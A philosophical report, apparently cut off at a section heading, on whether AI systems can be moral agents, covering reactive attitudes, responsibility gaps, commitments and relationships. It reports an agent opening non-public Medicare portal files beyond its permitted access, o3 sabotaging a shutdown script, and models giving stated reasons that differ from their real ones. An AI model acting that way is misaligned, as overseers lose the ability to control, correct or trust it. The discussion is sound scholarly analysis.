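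Smith and Vickers say that a responsible agent needs the capacities that are ordinary in the community. A critic might object that weak AI systems could meet this standard if they came to drive most cars and sort most job applications, because their capacities might then become the ordinary ones. Smith and Vickers reply that numbers alone do not make anyone a full member of the moral community. Even if 55 per cent of the world's population were three or younger, it would be wrong to blame a three-year-old for murder.

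This is plainly right about three-year-olds. But it means that "ordinary" can't mean "most common", so something else has to determine whose capacities set the standard. Smith and Vickers use human beings like us as the model. An extraterrestrial who never felt resentment or guilt, but who kept her promises and explained why when she couldn't, would fail their test, even though most people would probably find her easier to deal with than many humans who pass.

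Another objection is that nobody could tell a strong AI from a perfect imitation. Smith and Vickers answer that we cannot look inside other people's minds either, yet we blame them. However, they recommend more caution with machines, and borrow a rule from research on octopuses, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 600 million years ago. Scientists should attribute a human-like capacity to an octopus only if they cannot explain its behaviour any other way.

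The rule works less well for language models, because another explanation of their behaviour is always available. If an octopus behaved as though it were sorry, this would be surprising and might be informative, because it has never read an apology. A language model has trained on huge numbers of apologies, so the rule would exclude a model that really did feel guilt along with all those that merely write as though they did. To tell them apart, researchers would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as how the system produces its apology and whether it later acts differently when nobody is checking.

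### Strong and weak AI in 2026

Weak AI has no will by definition, so it is not responsible. It is harder to determine which existing systems are weak AI.

The AI systems of 2026 fit neither definition well. A language model can often pass for a person in a short written exchange, but no normal person holds thousands of conversations at once. Its overall behaviour is therefore distinguishable from a normal agent's, so it is not strong. To count as weak, it must have no will. Yet an AI agent may pursue a task for hours and try another route when the first one fails, which resembles having a will, although somebody else set the task. Smith and Vickers could say that the agent only seems to have a will, but they do not explain what a will involves apart from an inner life and emotions.

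The division also combines features that can occur separately. A cat has feelings but no grasp of morality, while a future machine might understand morality well and choose its own goals without feeling anything. Neither would behave just like a human adult. Asking about each capacity on its own would be more useful. Smith and Vickers would have good reason to exempt present systems, since nobody has yet shown that any of them feels resentment or guilt. But that verdict would depend on evidence, which could change, and not on the definition of "weak".

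### What our practices demand

Gogoshin thinks standards like Smith and Vickers's are far higher than those people apply to each other. Strawson tells us to look at our practices of holding people responsible. According to Gogoshin, these practices mostly respond to behaviour, because we cannot see why people do what they do. We ask people for their reasons when they have done something wrong, but their explanations are unreliable. When people behave well, we rarely ask whether they only wanted to impress somebody. By not blaming them, we approve of what they did, whatever their motive.

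Blame also works partly by conditioning. In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. But the friend's anger is unpleasant, which gives the man a different reason to keep his promises, and next time he may turn up only to avoid that anger.

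Gogoshin concludes that our practices require, and help to produce, the ability to follow moral norms reliably. Some people also develop what Gogoshin calls moral autonomy, the ability to act for moral reasons themselves, but blame alone does not produce this and the moral community does not require it. A robot that could reliably follow moral norms would therefore be responsible and a member of the community. It would not need to be hurt by disapproval, because its design would lead it to follow the norms, as disapproval leads people to. Gogoshin supports this by citing Strawson's remarks about the basic rules any society depends on.

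But motives do affect how people hold each other responsible, even though people often misjudge them. Anna's resentment depended on why Ben trod on her hand, and not only on what he did. Gogoshin accepts that people care about motives, but argues that their practices cannot distinguish between motives well enough. Yet people distinguish between them well enough to accept some excuses and reject others, which they would have no reason to do if they were concerned only with behaviour.

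Gogoshin's standard also has an odd result for persistent wrongdoers. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms, even though others treat them as responsible, lack the ability that makes people responsible. A lifelong swindler would then not be responsible for his frauds, while a generally honest man would be responsible for his one lie.

Gogoshin concedes that blaming robots would create a "blame vacuum". Robots cannot feel guilty or accept forgiveness, and people might use them as scapegoats. But some human beings, including people struggling with addiction or mental disorder, cannot always give their victims what they want either. Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures" for both robots and these people, meaning institutions that help wrongdoers make amends, or make amends on their behalf, and support the people they have harmed. This is a good proposal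 even if robots are not responsible. Funds already compensate people hit by uninsured drivers, for example, without holding the car responsible.

### Love for a machine without consciousness

Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, gives a different argument against requiring an inner life. He argues that a machine with sophisticated enough functions could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love, and therefore of moral concern, even if it were not conscious.

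If Antill is right, Smith and Vickers's requirement is too strict for at least some attitudes. But it takes less to be a fit object of love than a fit target of blame. Parents love newborn babies, whom nobody could properly resent, and Strawson thought that even the objective attitude could include some kinds of love. An argument that people can fittingly love a machine therefore supports treating it as a moral patient. To show that the machine was also a moral agent, Antill would need to argue that it was fit for the kind of love two adults have for each other, in which either one's indifference can hurt the other. A machine fit for this kind of love would also be nearly a fit target of resentment.

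### Partial responsibility

The philosopher Daniel Tigard takes a position between these extremes. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), he accepts that AI systems are too unlike us to have the same sorts of responsibility as humans, but he thinks that our attitudes and practices come first and can adapt to new kinds of agent. He draws on Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability. According to Gogoshin, Tigard suggests that an artificial agent might have the feature required for one of these, and be responsible only in that respect.

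Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, uses the same distinction and concludes that current AI systems are exempt in every respect. He asks when a reactive attitude is fitting, or roughly, when there is a reason of the right kind to feel it. On attributability, he thinks that machines have no character of their own because they do not care about anything, and that any values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them.

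Answerability requires judgement. Tollon distinguishes explaining an output from justifying it. Explaining it means describing how the system arrived at it, while justifying it means showing that it was appropriate by some outside standard. A medical program may help a doctor reach a judgement, but in his view it makes none itself, so nobody can ask whether its judgement was good.

Tollon distinguishes two kinds of anger in his discussion of accountability. If your phone freezes just as you are buying running shoes at a discount, it makes sense to be angry that you missed the discount, but not to want revenge on the phone. Anger that seeks revenge responds to someone's failure to give other people's interests enough weight. AI systems cannot weigh interests in this way or take up a victim's point of view, so Tollon concludes that this kind of anger towards them is unfitting.

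Parts of this need updating, because a language model in 2026 can do more than give technical explanations. It can defend a decision at length, consider an objection and concede the point. But its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the decision, as happened in Turpin's experiments on earlier models. In that case, its defence would be poor evidence of judgement. Tollon now needs an argument that this is true of every such defence.

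Tigard has also proposed a more modest goal, technological answerability, which is a system's capacity to recognise when people are demanding an answer and to respond accordingly. Tollon gives the example of a viewer who asks Netflix why it recommended a show. The reason may be her viewing history or a sponsorship deal, and a true answer would be useful to her even though no one would call the software responsible. Similarly, if the assistant truthfully told Nadia that it had mentioned her treatment because Owen had asked for a serious reason, she would know what to guard against. Tollon warns that companies might prefer answers that merely satisfy people. For example, a warm apology could stop Nadia from asking who had tested the assistant before her employer bought it.

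Perhaps people need a new attitude for such cases. In *Rage Against the Machine*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes being furious at supermarket checkout machines that lock shoppers out until an attendant confirms they are not stealing. Williams suggests that such anger belongs to a stance between the participant and objective attitudes. Someone who takes this stance does more than manage the machine, but does not treat it as responsible. Williams thinks the participant attitude is appropriate only if both sides can reason with each other and can contest and change the norms between them.

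The description of the anger is convincing, but this stance may not last once a person thinks about what she is angry at. A shopper who feels insulted by a checkout machine can work out that the supermarket decided to treat customers as suspects. Williams accepts this for the checkout machine but not for ChatGPT, since its creators do not directly determine what it writes. The proposal is more useful for ChatGPT, because a user may dislike the pattern in its answers but be unable to trace it to anybody's attitude.

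### Things a robot should not do

Even a robot that behaved as well as a person might not be permitted to do everything a person may do. In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho considers robots that can follow moral norms without supervision but have no emotions or consciousness. Ho argues against what Ho calls the equivalence thesis, the claim that the same moral reasons would apply to such a robot as to a human being in the same situation.

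Suppose Jane falls on some stairs and is in pain but not badly hurt. A stranger, Charlie, sees her and walks away. Ho thinks Charlie may have had no duty to help, but that Jane can still resent his indifference, because human beings are by default in relationships in which they expect some goodwill. This gives Charlie a reason to help her, and perhaps to offer again after she has waved him away. Ho calls this a human-relative reason. A robot has no such reason, because it has no attitudes to express and is not a party to such relationships.

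This matters for paternalism, which means interfering with people against their will for their own good. Someone who interferes needs reasons that outweigh the other person's wish to be left alone. If a human has one more reason to interfere than a robot does, there will be borderline cases in which only the human may interfere.

Ho illustrates the difference with the film *I, Robot*. After a car accident, a robot can save either a detective called Spooner or a girl. Spooner repeatedly tells it to save the girl, but it saves him because it calculates that he has a 45 per cent chance of survival and she has 11 per cent. Spooner distrusts robots from then on. Ho says his resentment towards the robot is empty, whereas he could have blamed a human rescuer who made the same choice. She could have told him that she meant no disrespect, and he might have forgiven her.

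Ho makes a related claim about robots that blame people. If a couple are arguing loudly in a shopping centre, a human shopper could reasonably complain, because the couple are showing her a lack of consideration. But according to Ho, a robot there on an errand would always be meddling if it told them off, because it has no relationship with them for their behaviour to damage. Ho does not say that robots should never criticise anyone, since other reasons may outweigh this objection.

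A rescuer's concern probably doesn't give her a greater right to override someone's wishes. A woman who has refused help twice may find a stranger's concern more intrusive than a machine's indifference. Ho is more persuasive about what happens afterwards. People who interfere with others should be prepared to explain themselves, and a robot of the kind Ho describes can't do this in a way that would mean much to Spooner. But an identifiable person could answer for the robot's decisions. This would meet at least part of the objection, since Ho agrees that resentment should be directed at the people who deploy a robot.

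### Making sense of harm

Resentment is not always easy to redirect. Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, considers people harmed by AI systems where there seems to be a responsibility gap. Victims of ordinary wrongs adjust their attitudes as they learn more about what happened, as Anna might with Ben, and Rebera argues that this adjustment is an important part of how they make sense of the harm.

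AI agents can disrupt the process. The victim may then suffer a further harm, which Rebera calls hermeneutic because it concerns her understanding of the first. Nadia might begin by resenting the assistant for breaking its promise. A colleague reminds her that it is only software, so she tries to resent the company that made it, but nobody there knew about her treatment or chose to reveal it. Then she rereads the assistant's apology and is angry with it again. She might learn every fact about how the message came to be sent and still not know whether to think of it as a betrayal or as something like a burst pipe.

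Rebera holds that this harm can occur whether or not responsibility gaps are real. Even if a manager was clearly negligent in Nadia's case, it might take her months to find out, and the negligence would be a much less personal wrong than the one she thought she had suffered.

People also have to make sense of earthquakes, and they do so without resenting anyone. But an earthquake does not provoke resentment as a broken promise does. If the trouble arises because an assistant's behavior provokes resentment in that way, developers could reduce it. After a serious failure, the assistant could report what it had done and name a person to complain to, instead of apologizing.

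Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and argue that the real problem is gaps in control. Focusing on control is useful for preventing accidents, but victims may also want to know what attitude to take to an accident that has already happened. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that the debate still depends on an older question, the significance of the reactive attitudes. People who think responsibility is mainly about who should repair the damage will see no gap as long as somebody pays, while those who think it essentially involves resentment and guilt may see one even after everyone has been compensated.

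### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In October, a company executive answered for it at a parliamentary hearing.

If a human contractor had opened the files out of curiosity, she would have been an obvious target of indignation. Smith and Vickers would exempt the agent unless it had emotions, and Tollon would exempt it unless it could weigh the interests of the people whose privacy was at stake. Even Gogoshin requires an agent to follow moral norms reliably, and opening private files counts against this. The agent is therefore something to manage, and people can restrict its access, retrain it or shut it down without resenting it.

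The company is a better target for indignation, but how much is fitting depends on what its staff knew and did. If they had reason to expect that an agent would go where it shouldn't, and let it run without proper safeguards, they showed too little regard for other people's privacy. If they took every reasonable precaution, less indignation is fitting. The same test applies to whoever was responsible for protecting the portal.

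On Tollefsen's account, it could make sense to question an executive even if the executive had no part in what the agent did, because Parliament was addressing the company. A company can deliberate about a complaint and change what it does, but it needs a person to speak for it, who can admit a fault and make commitments on its behalf. This may not be enough for Rebera's purposes, because people who used the portal could learn from the hearing who would fix the problem and still not know how to feel about the intrusion itself.

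The agent's records could help a hearing of this kind, as a flight recorder helps crash investigators. A truthful answer from the agent about why it opened the files would also help, which is what Tigard's technological answerability is for. But a promise from the agent not to do it again would be worth very little, because if the company replaced the agent the next month, there would be nothing left to hold to the promise. If the company broke a promise of its own, Parliament could still call it back.

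## Whether complexity and independently sustained relationships are enough together

When an OpenAI agent opened files on the Medicare portal, the company alone answered for it. Henry VI of England was in a similar position when he became king in 1422, at nine months old. A council governed in his name and made and kept agreements for him. He had a place in many relationships, but other people sustained his side of each one.

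### The joint claim

An obvious way to combine complexity with relationships is what this report calls the joint claim. On this view, a complex entity is a moral agent if it can sustain its own side of relationships of mutual demand without others doing so on its behalf.

The joint claim improves on both of the ideas it combines. Complexity alone would count hurricanes as moral agents, though they are accountable to nobody, and a place in relationships alone would count infant kings. Neither meets the joint condition. A recluse who avoids everyone does meet it, because the relationship condition requires only that she be able to sustain her side of a relationship. But the joint condition is meant to be sufficient for moral agency, not necessary, so a system that fails it might still be a moral agent for some other reason.

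"Independently" cannot mean without any help. A man who relies on a calendar to remember his friends' birthdays is still the one keeping up the friendships. It is more useful to ask whether the entity does each of the following for itself:

- It lasts, and it retains what has passed between it and others.
- It owns its commitments, so that it is the one who has to keep or defend them.
- It changes in response to what others say to it.
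- It can refuse what others ask, including those who made it.

### Which entity is the other party

Nadia complained to "the assistant", but that name could refer to several things. The philosopher David Chalmers compares them in his Flatiron Institute talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and argues that users deal with "quasi-agents", virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

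Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains how Chalmers reaches this view. The model itself is a poor candidate because it is a set of numbers, which compute nothing until hardware runs them. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since the same chips serve many users at once and a chat can move between chips without anyone noticing. A third candidate is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware, but a service may switch models partway through the conversation. Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

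*Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends identifying the mind with the virtual instance, even when the model changes. This implies that one conversation can involve several minds, so one might have made Nadia the promise and another apologized to her. The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that users have any lasting conversational partner, and calls the impression of one an illusion.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, a forum post, compares LLM conversation partners to an Amazon shopping cart. The cart runs on computers in many places, but it is real, and a shopper can return to it. This is a good reason to think that a conversation thread can last. However, the cart lasts because Amazon stores it, and a thread depends on its provider in the same way. People need others for food and medicine, but not a company to store their memories.

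The other party might instead be a character. According to *A Case Study in Engineering a Conversational Programming Assistant's Persona* (2023), a chat is an exercise in writing dialogue, and the model writes one character's lines. The researchers made their character confident, insecure, kindly or arrogant by slightly changing the text that preceded the conversation. Developers now also train a default character into their models, which makes the character more stable, but they still decide what it is like.

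The company is the only candidate that clearly lasts, keeps records of complaints and can promise a change on its own behalf. But if Nadia's relationship is with the company, the joint claim supports calling the company, not the assistant, a moral agent.

The choice also affects who would be responsible for what. The blogger timfduffy argues in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?* that language models can be responsible, and leans towards blaming the instance that acted. He compares blaming one instance for another's choice to blaming you for what a version of you did in a parallel world. The comparison seems right if the two instances' conversations have little in common. But if a thousand instances of one model all betray secrets in similar circumstances, the model probably explains why, and blaming each instance separately would miss that.

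### What a conversation changes

*Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024), which proposes a design for AI agents, gives a formula for what a reply depends on. Slightly simplified, it is:

u ~ Talker(u | c, I; Φ)

The system samples the reply u from a range of possible replies. The probability of each reply depends on the context c, the instructions I and the model's parameters Φ. The context includes the latest message, the conversation so far and anything relevant the system has saved to memory.

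Nadia's complaint becomes part of c and can make every later reply in the conversation more careful, but Φ stays the same. The assistant may write that it will not do this again, but the complaint can affect its behaviour only while its text, or a saved note about it, is in the context. Many assistants could save such notes by 2026, so Nadia's next conversation might benefit, though her colleague's would not. To make the assistant more discreet with everyone, the company would have to rewrite the instructions or retrain the model.

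A human secretary who took Nadia's complaint to heart would also become more careful with other people's secrets, without anyone arranging it. An AI agent that writes its own notes comes closer to this, because it could record a general rule about health and clients. But the company can delete the note or restore an earlier version of the system, and nobody can return the secretary to an earlier state.

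Perhaps the retraining should count as part of the assistant, just as the slow changes in a secretary's brain are part of her. But people at the company decide which complaints to train on and what the model should learn from them. Including the retraining therefore means including those people, and the result is more like a corporation than an assistant.

A single conversation could still last long enough to involve a moral agent. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, could hold a conversation but soon forgot it. If he had deliberately insulted a nurse, she could have fairly objected on the spot. Lasting memory matters for sustaining a relationship, but a person can apparently be answerable without it, at least for a few minutes. A conversation thread that met every other requirement for moral agency might also be answerable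 while it lasted.

### Whether language models own commitments

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models have no commitments of their own. On this account, responsible agents act in ways that express their commitments. A man who deliberately deceives a friend commits himself to a course of action, while one who hurts somebody during an epileptic seizure does not. To own a commitment, an agent must see its actions as its own and have what Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, which means its thoughts have meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer lacks this. Its reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken but hasn't made a mistake.

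Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore produce a promise one time and a refusal another time. As with Bringsjord's robot PERI, the randomness does not make this a free choice, though it may look like one. Keshet also denies that models make choices when they "reason" before answering. Such a model may produce several solutions and select the most common one, but it does not endorse that solution as its own conclusion.

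Keshet is right that random sampling is not choice, but the case for thinking that language models make choices need not depend on sampling. Engineers can make a model always pick the most likely next piece of text, and this would not weaken the case. The important question is what determines the probabilities. If a refusal becomes likely because Nadia asked for secrecy, the model's output depends on the kind of fact that a moral agent would consider.

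Keshet answers that statistical patterns in language determine the probabilities, and that a model never treats a reason as a reason. This is harder to establish than it sounds, because a cell-by-cell description of a secretary's brain would not mention reasons or commitments either, though she has both. Keshet also argues against functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not give a model commitments. Functionalists can agree, because they care about how a system's internal states work together, as their answer to Block's lookup table showed.

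Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. Keshet says that models learn to predict text that people have written and that training never uses sampling, but this is true only of the first stage. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the model's past outputs help to shape it. This falls well short of owning a commitment, but it is more than copying patterns from human writing.

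Keshet gives the example of a model that generates the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one context and a justification for breaking them in another. It does not reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A student in a debating club may also argue both sides, but her friends can ask her afterwards what she really thinks.

How much the example proves depends on whether the model or the thread is supposed to have the commitment. The contradiction counts against the model, but if each thread is a separate entity, two conversations that disagree are no more contradictory than two people who disagree. Within one conversation, a recent model can often detect a contradiction and withdraw one of its statements. Promises, however, require an entity that both lasts and remains committed. The model lasts but often takes no consistent position across conversations, while a thread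 may take a fairly consistent position but is over once the conversation ends and nobody returns to it.

Promising also requires some self-knowledge. Nobody should promise to keep a secret if she has no idea whether she will. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) reviews experiments on whether models have such knowledge. Models can predict their own behaviour to some extent, and models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that tendency when asked. In another experiment, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and checked whether its reports about itself reflected the change. He found a limited and very unreliable awareness of this kind.

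These results suggest that an assistant's promise can be connected with its later behavior. But a forecast is different from a promise. A smoker may correctly predict that she will have a cigarette tonight, but if she has promised not to, the prediction does not excuse her. Fenoglio makes the related point that reports about oneself become commitments only within a practice where others can challenge them and the speaker has to bear the consequences.

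### Standing behind one's words

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) gives a different reason for doubting that a machine can own a moral judgement. In the main example, Adam's father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly.

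Sparrow thinks Adam's behaviour is a caricature of moral thought. By contrast, using an app to calculate mortgage payments is not shallow, because it does not matter who does the arithmetic. Adam's decision remains his own even if he takes advice. Any remorse he later feels will be about what he decided, not about how the app was programmed.

Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that the value of moral advice depends partly on who gives it. A woman who once had to make such a decision about her own mother may have advice worth hearing for Adam, though the same words would be banal on a tea towel. She can "stand behind" her words because of the life she has led and the seriousness with which she speaks. Sparrow thinks machines cannot do this because they have no such lives and lack faces and bodies expressive enough for us to tell real remorse from feigned remorse.

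*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) replies with a different version of the story. An AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can accurately predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide, time is running out, and nobody else knows him as well as Hal does. Adam no longer seems shallow if he asks Hal which decision would best fit his own values and his father's. Gogoshin adds that even a message on a tea towel can be worth taking seriously.

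This is a good defence of Adam, but it does not show that Hal can stand behind its advice. Hal tells Adam what Adam's values support, and Gogoshin accepts that Hal may have no values of its own. Gogoshin's other replies are more relevant to whether a machine could be a moral agent. One is that people usually do wrong because they are selfish, impulsive or weak-willed, not because they face an insoluble dilemma, and that a machine might follow its own advice better than a human does. Gogoshin also suggests that something could notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse.

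Sparrow's requirement of an expressive body seems too strict. After a stroke in 1995, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little more than his left eyelid, but he dictated a memoir by blinking. If he had apologised to someone this way, that person could have believed him. Sparrow could reply that people understood Bauby because he had already lived an ordinary human life. That reply makes his life more important than his face. It is also the part of Sparrow's argument that applies best to current assistants, which can write movingly about betrayal but have never lost a friend by betraying one.

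In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) extend the argument from moral advice to ordinary statements. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who asserts something takes responsibility for justifying it. In one of his examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but does nothing about it, because he does not understand what his words imply. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output gives us a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it. They noted that ChatGPT could not stop at a red light, or be held responsible for failing to. AI agents can now act on much of what they write, so the first limit matters less than it did, but they still cannot be held responsible. Nadia's employer would therefore be unwise to accept the assistant's word that no other secrets had got out.

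### Being able to refuse

Someone who can never say no has little control over her side of a relationship. Language models refuse requests every day, often giving moral reasons, and in 2025 Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. Ending a conversation looks like walking away from a relationship, but the user could start another conversation, and Anthropic could remove the ability.

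These refusals mostly follow the developer's policy. That does not make them worthless, since a bank clerk who refuses to open the vault for a stranger is also following a policy. But the clerk could refuse her employer as well. If the manager told her to forge a signature, she could resign, and the bank could not change her mind by adjusting her brain, whereas a developer that dislikes a model's refusals can train them away.

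Some systems have resisted their developers' instructions in experiments. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. Such disobedience need not be refusal. The model was working through mathematics problems, and training may have rewarded it for getting past obstacles to finishing a task. To count as refusal in the relevant sense, the resistance would have to depend on whether the demand was reasonable.

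Developers have strong reasons to keep the power to correct and shut down their systems, since a model with bad values could refuse correction just as firmly as one with good values. It might therefore be wise to build assistants that lack independence, but having a good reason to build them that way doesn't make them independent.

### Rules that come from outside

An entity might pass all these tests and still owe everything about itself to its makers. Patrick Hew argues in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014) that this would rule out moral agency. His example is a mousetrap, which acts entirely on rules that people gave it, so those people bear all the responsibility for what it does.

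Hew turns this into a general test, which traces a system's rules back to whatever supplied them, then to whatever supplied each supplier's rules, and so on. If every such chain reaches an outside human after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent. A learning machine fails, although it changes its own behaviour, because a person wrote the program that makes the changes. Adding steps does not help. If a machine built a machine that built a mousetrap, the mousetrap would be no more praiseworthy, and the people who started the process would still be responsible for it. The way to avoid this result is through a loop, in which a system rewrites its own rules, and the mechanism that supplies them, so thoroughly that nothing of the originals remains.

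Language models fail this test because millions of people wrote the text they learn from and engineers chose the training methods. Developers also use existing models to write or grade some of the training material for new ones, but this only adds steps to chains that still lead back to people.

Hew says that a normal adult passes because she helps supply her own rules. It is unclear why the same isn't true of a learning machine. The machine's method of learning is fixed, but so are many of the ways a human brain learns. An adult can question what her parents taught her, but she does so with abilities that came from her genes and upbringing. If these abilities count as hers because they are part of her, a machine's learning program might count as the machine's own for the same reason.

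Hew could point out that evolution, unlike an engineer, is not a human with purposes. But suppose two women are exactly alike, except that one developed from an ordinary embryo and the other from an embryo whose genes a scientist had written letter by letter. It would be strange if we could blame only the first for stealing. The second woman's origin would matter if the scientist still controlled her, but the test concerns where her rules came from, not who controls her now.

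### Design and manipulation

Hakli and Mäkelä relied on Alfred Mele's view of autonomy, which Mele supports with a case of manipulation involving two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values hard work. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, until her dean has her secretly brainwashed to share Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is equally happy with her life, but Mele thinks she is not autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to judge and control her own values.

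Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that designing a machine is like manipulating a person through what Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control, in which people do exactly what they want but someone else has secretly determined what they want. A machine's designers determine its goals and how it chooses. It cannot escape this control by rewriting itself, because the original design determines how it evaluates possible changes. Companies are also designed, but Courtenage thinks they can be responsible because their human members have wills that the design does not control.

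Other people and earlier events shape human beings too, which is a problem for this argument. Derk Pereboom illustrates this with four cases in which a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. In the first case, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly. In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life. In the third, strict training at home and in his community made him selfish. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true. Plum can respond to reasons in every case. Pereboom thinks that Plum does not deserve blame in the first case, and that no case differs from the next in a way that matters. He concludes that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame.

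Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction that if the ordinary Plum is responsible, and the cases don't differ in any important way, then the manipulated Plum is responsible too. Neither argument helps someone who wants to exempt designed machines and still blame people, because that position requires a relevant difference between design and upbringing.

Having designers with purposes does not by itself rule out a machine's being a moral agent, since parents have purposes too. Having outside causes for its behaviour does not rule it out either. As timfduffy points out, a model's weights, context and some randomness determine what it does, much as genes, environment and randomness determine what people do. Gogoshin adds that philosophers still disagree about what makes even a person's values her own.

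Courtenage partly concedes the point. He discusses the philosopher Michael Garnett's view that people can be free enough to be responsible despite the influence of teachers and others, if that influence is weak enough. A machine with a sufficiently general design might be free enough too. Courtenage imagines a robot whose only goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how. He does not say where the threshold would be. It is hard to say whether language models would meet it, because a goal such as being helpful is very general, but developers can test thousands of replies and keep training until they like the results. Parents rarely have that much control over their children, and teenagers can argue with them.

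Mele's example suggests a better way to distinguish the cases. The brainwashing wronged Beth partly because she already had values and a way of judging them. A newborn has neither, so a newborn's parents override nothing when they start to teach their child. A model's first training is like this. But if an assistant had come to keep secrets because it cared about the people who confided in it, and the company then retrained it to disclose those secrets, the retraining would be much more like what happened to Beth.

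People can also outgrow a bad start. If Beth had thirty years to reconsider her new values and still held them, most of us would eventually call them hers. So the fact that a machine was engineered seems less important than whether it can later revise the values its makers gave it. Formosa and his co-authors deny that current systems can do this.

### Thin and rich relationships

Even for a system that passed every test of independence, the joint claim would depend on what counts as a relationship. If two beings have a relationship whenever they deal with each other repeatedly and each responds to how the other behaves, many people have one with a companion chatbot. The chatbot asks about their day, mentions old quarrels and apologises when they complain. A defender of the joint claim could object that the company keeps the relationship going. In February 2023, for example, the company behind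 the chatbot Replika restricted erotic role play, and users protested that their companions had become cold overnight.

Dogs are a harder case, because a dog sustains its own side of a relationship. A sheepdog remembers its owner for years, changes its behaviour when she scolds it and sometimes refuses to come. It also does its part in play, as Behdadi describes. On an undemanding reading of "relationship" and "commitment", a sheepdog is complex and independent enough to meet both conditions, so the joint claim would make it morally answerable for what it does. But few people would think that a dog that took food from the table had wronged anyone.

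The obvious remedy is to require richer relationships, in which each side understands the other's demands, recognises that they can be legitimate and can answer them, which dogs probably cannot do. But under the joint claim, something would then be a moral agent if it were complex and could understand and answer moral demands. Capacity theorists already thought that moral agency depended on these abilities. Requiring complexity as well adds nothing, since anything with these abilities would be complex enough. Anyone unsure whether a machine understood demands would be equally unsure whether it could have such relationships.

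So the claim that complexity and independently sustained relationships are together enough for moral agency covers too many things on a thin reading, and on a rich reading it seems to be the same as the capacity view.

### What a relational view can answer

A defender of relationships might reply with Fenoglio's argument that owning a commitment means holding a position in a practice where others can challenge what you say, penalise you and withdraw their trust. On this view, owning a commitment is not a capacity, and nobody could discover it by studying a system in isolation, just as a doctor could not tell from someone's blood that she was married. Language models would therefore lack commitments however capable they became, because only people judge what the models produce and answer for it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

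Brandom's account explains how the position could depend on both sides. As Sparrow and Flenady describe it, I count as a good chess player only if others recognise me as one and I recognise them as good judges of chess. Similarly, one person cannot create a system of commitments alone, because others must have the authority to hold her to them.

This is persuasive about particular commitments but less so about moral agency in general. A promise to Nadia depends on Nadia, and a treasurer's duties depend on a club. But if being answerable required recognition, a community's prejudices could again decide who was answerable. Giving a machine the right position also would not obviously make it a moral agent. Suppose a law required every AI agent to have a permanent record and a deposit of money, which its victims could claim whenever it broke a promise. That might be an excellent law, but if the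 agent understood nothing, losing the deposit would be as mechanical as a vending machine returning a coin.

The best relational reply is therefore that moral agents do need certain abilities, but that this does not make relationships irrelevant. Like speaking French, accepting a complaint is an ability that nobody can explain without mentioning other people. A theorist who tried to list the abilities without referring to relationships would not know which ones to include. She might list a good memory and skill in argument but leave out the ability to see that Nadia had a right to ask for secrecy.

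On this view, the rich reading differs from the capacity view because the capacities are themselves relational. If Hieronymi is right that people expect of each other what they can ordinarily manage, relationships also help determine how much of an ability is enough. Capacity theorists could accept much of this. Semler, for example, requires moral agents to have moral concepts, and some of those concepts, such as betrayal, refer to relationships. The remaining disagreement is about whether every moral ability is relational. Someone can see that it is wrong to torture a cat without thinking that the cat has made a demand or that anyone will complain. A relational theorist has to say either that the person is imagining a demand on the cat's behalf or that this part of morality needs a different explanation.

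## How people in fact blame machines

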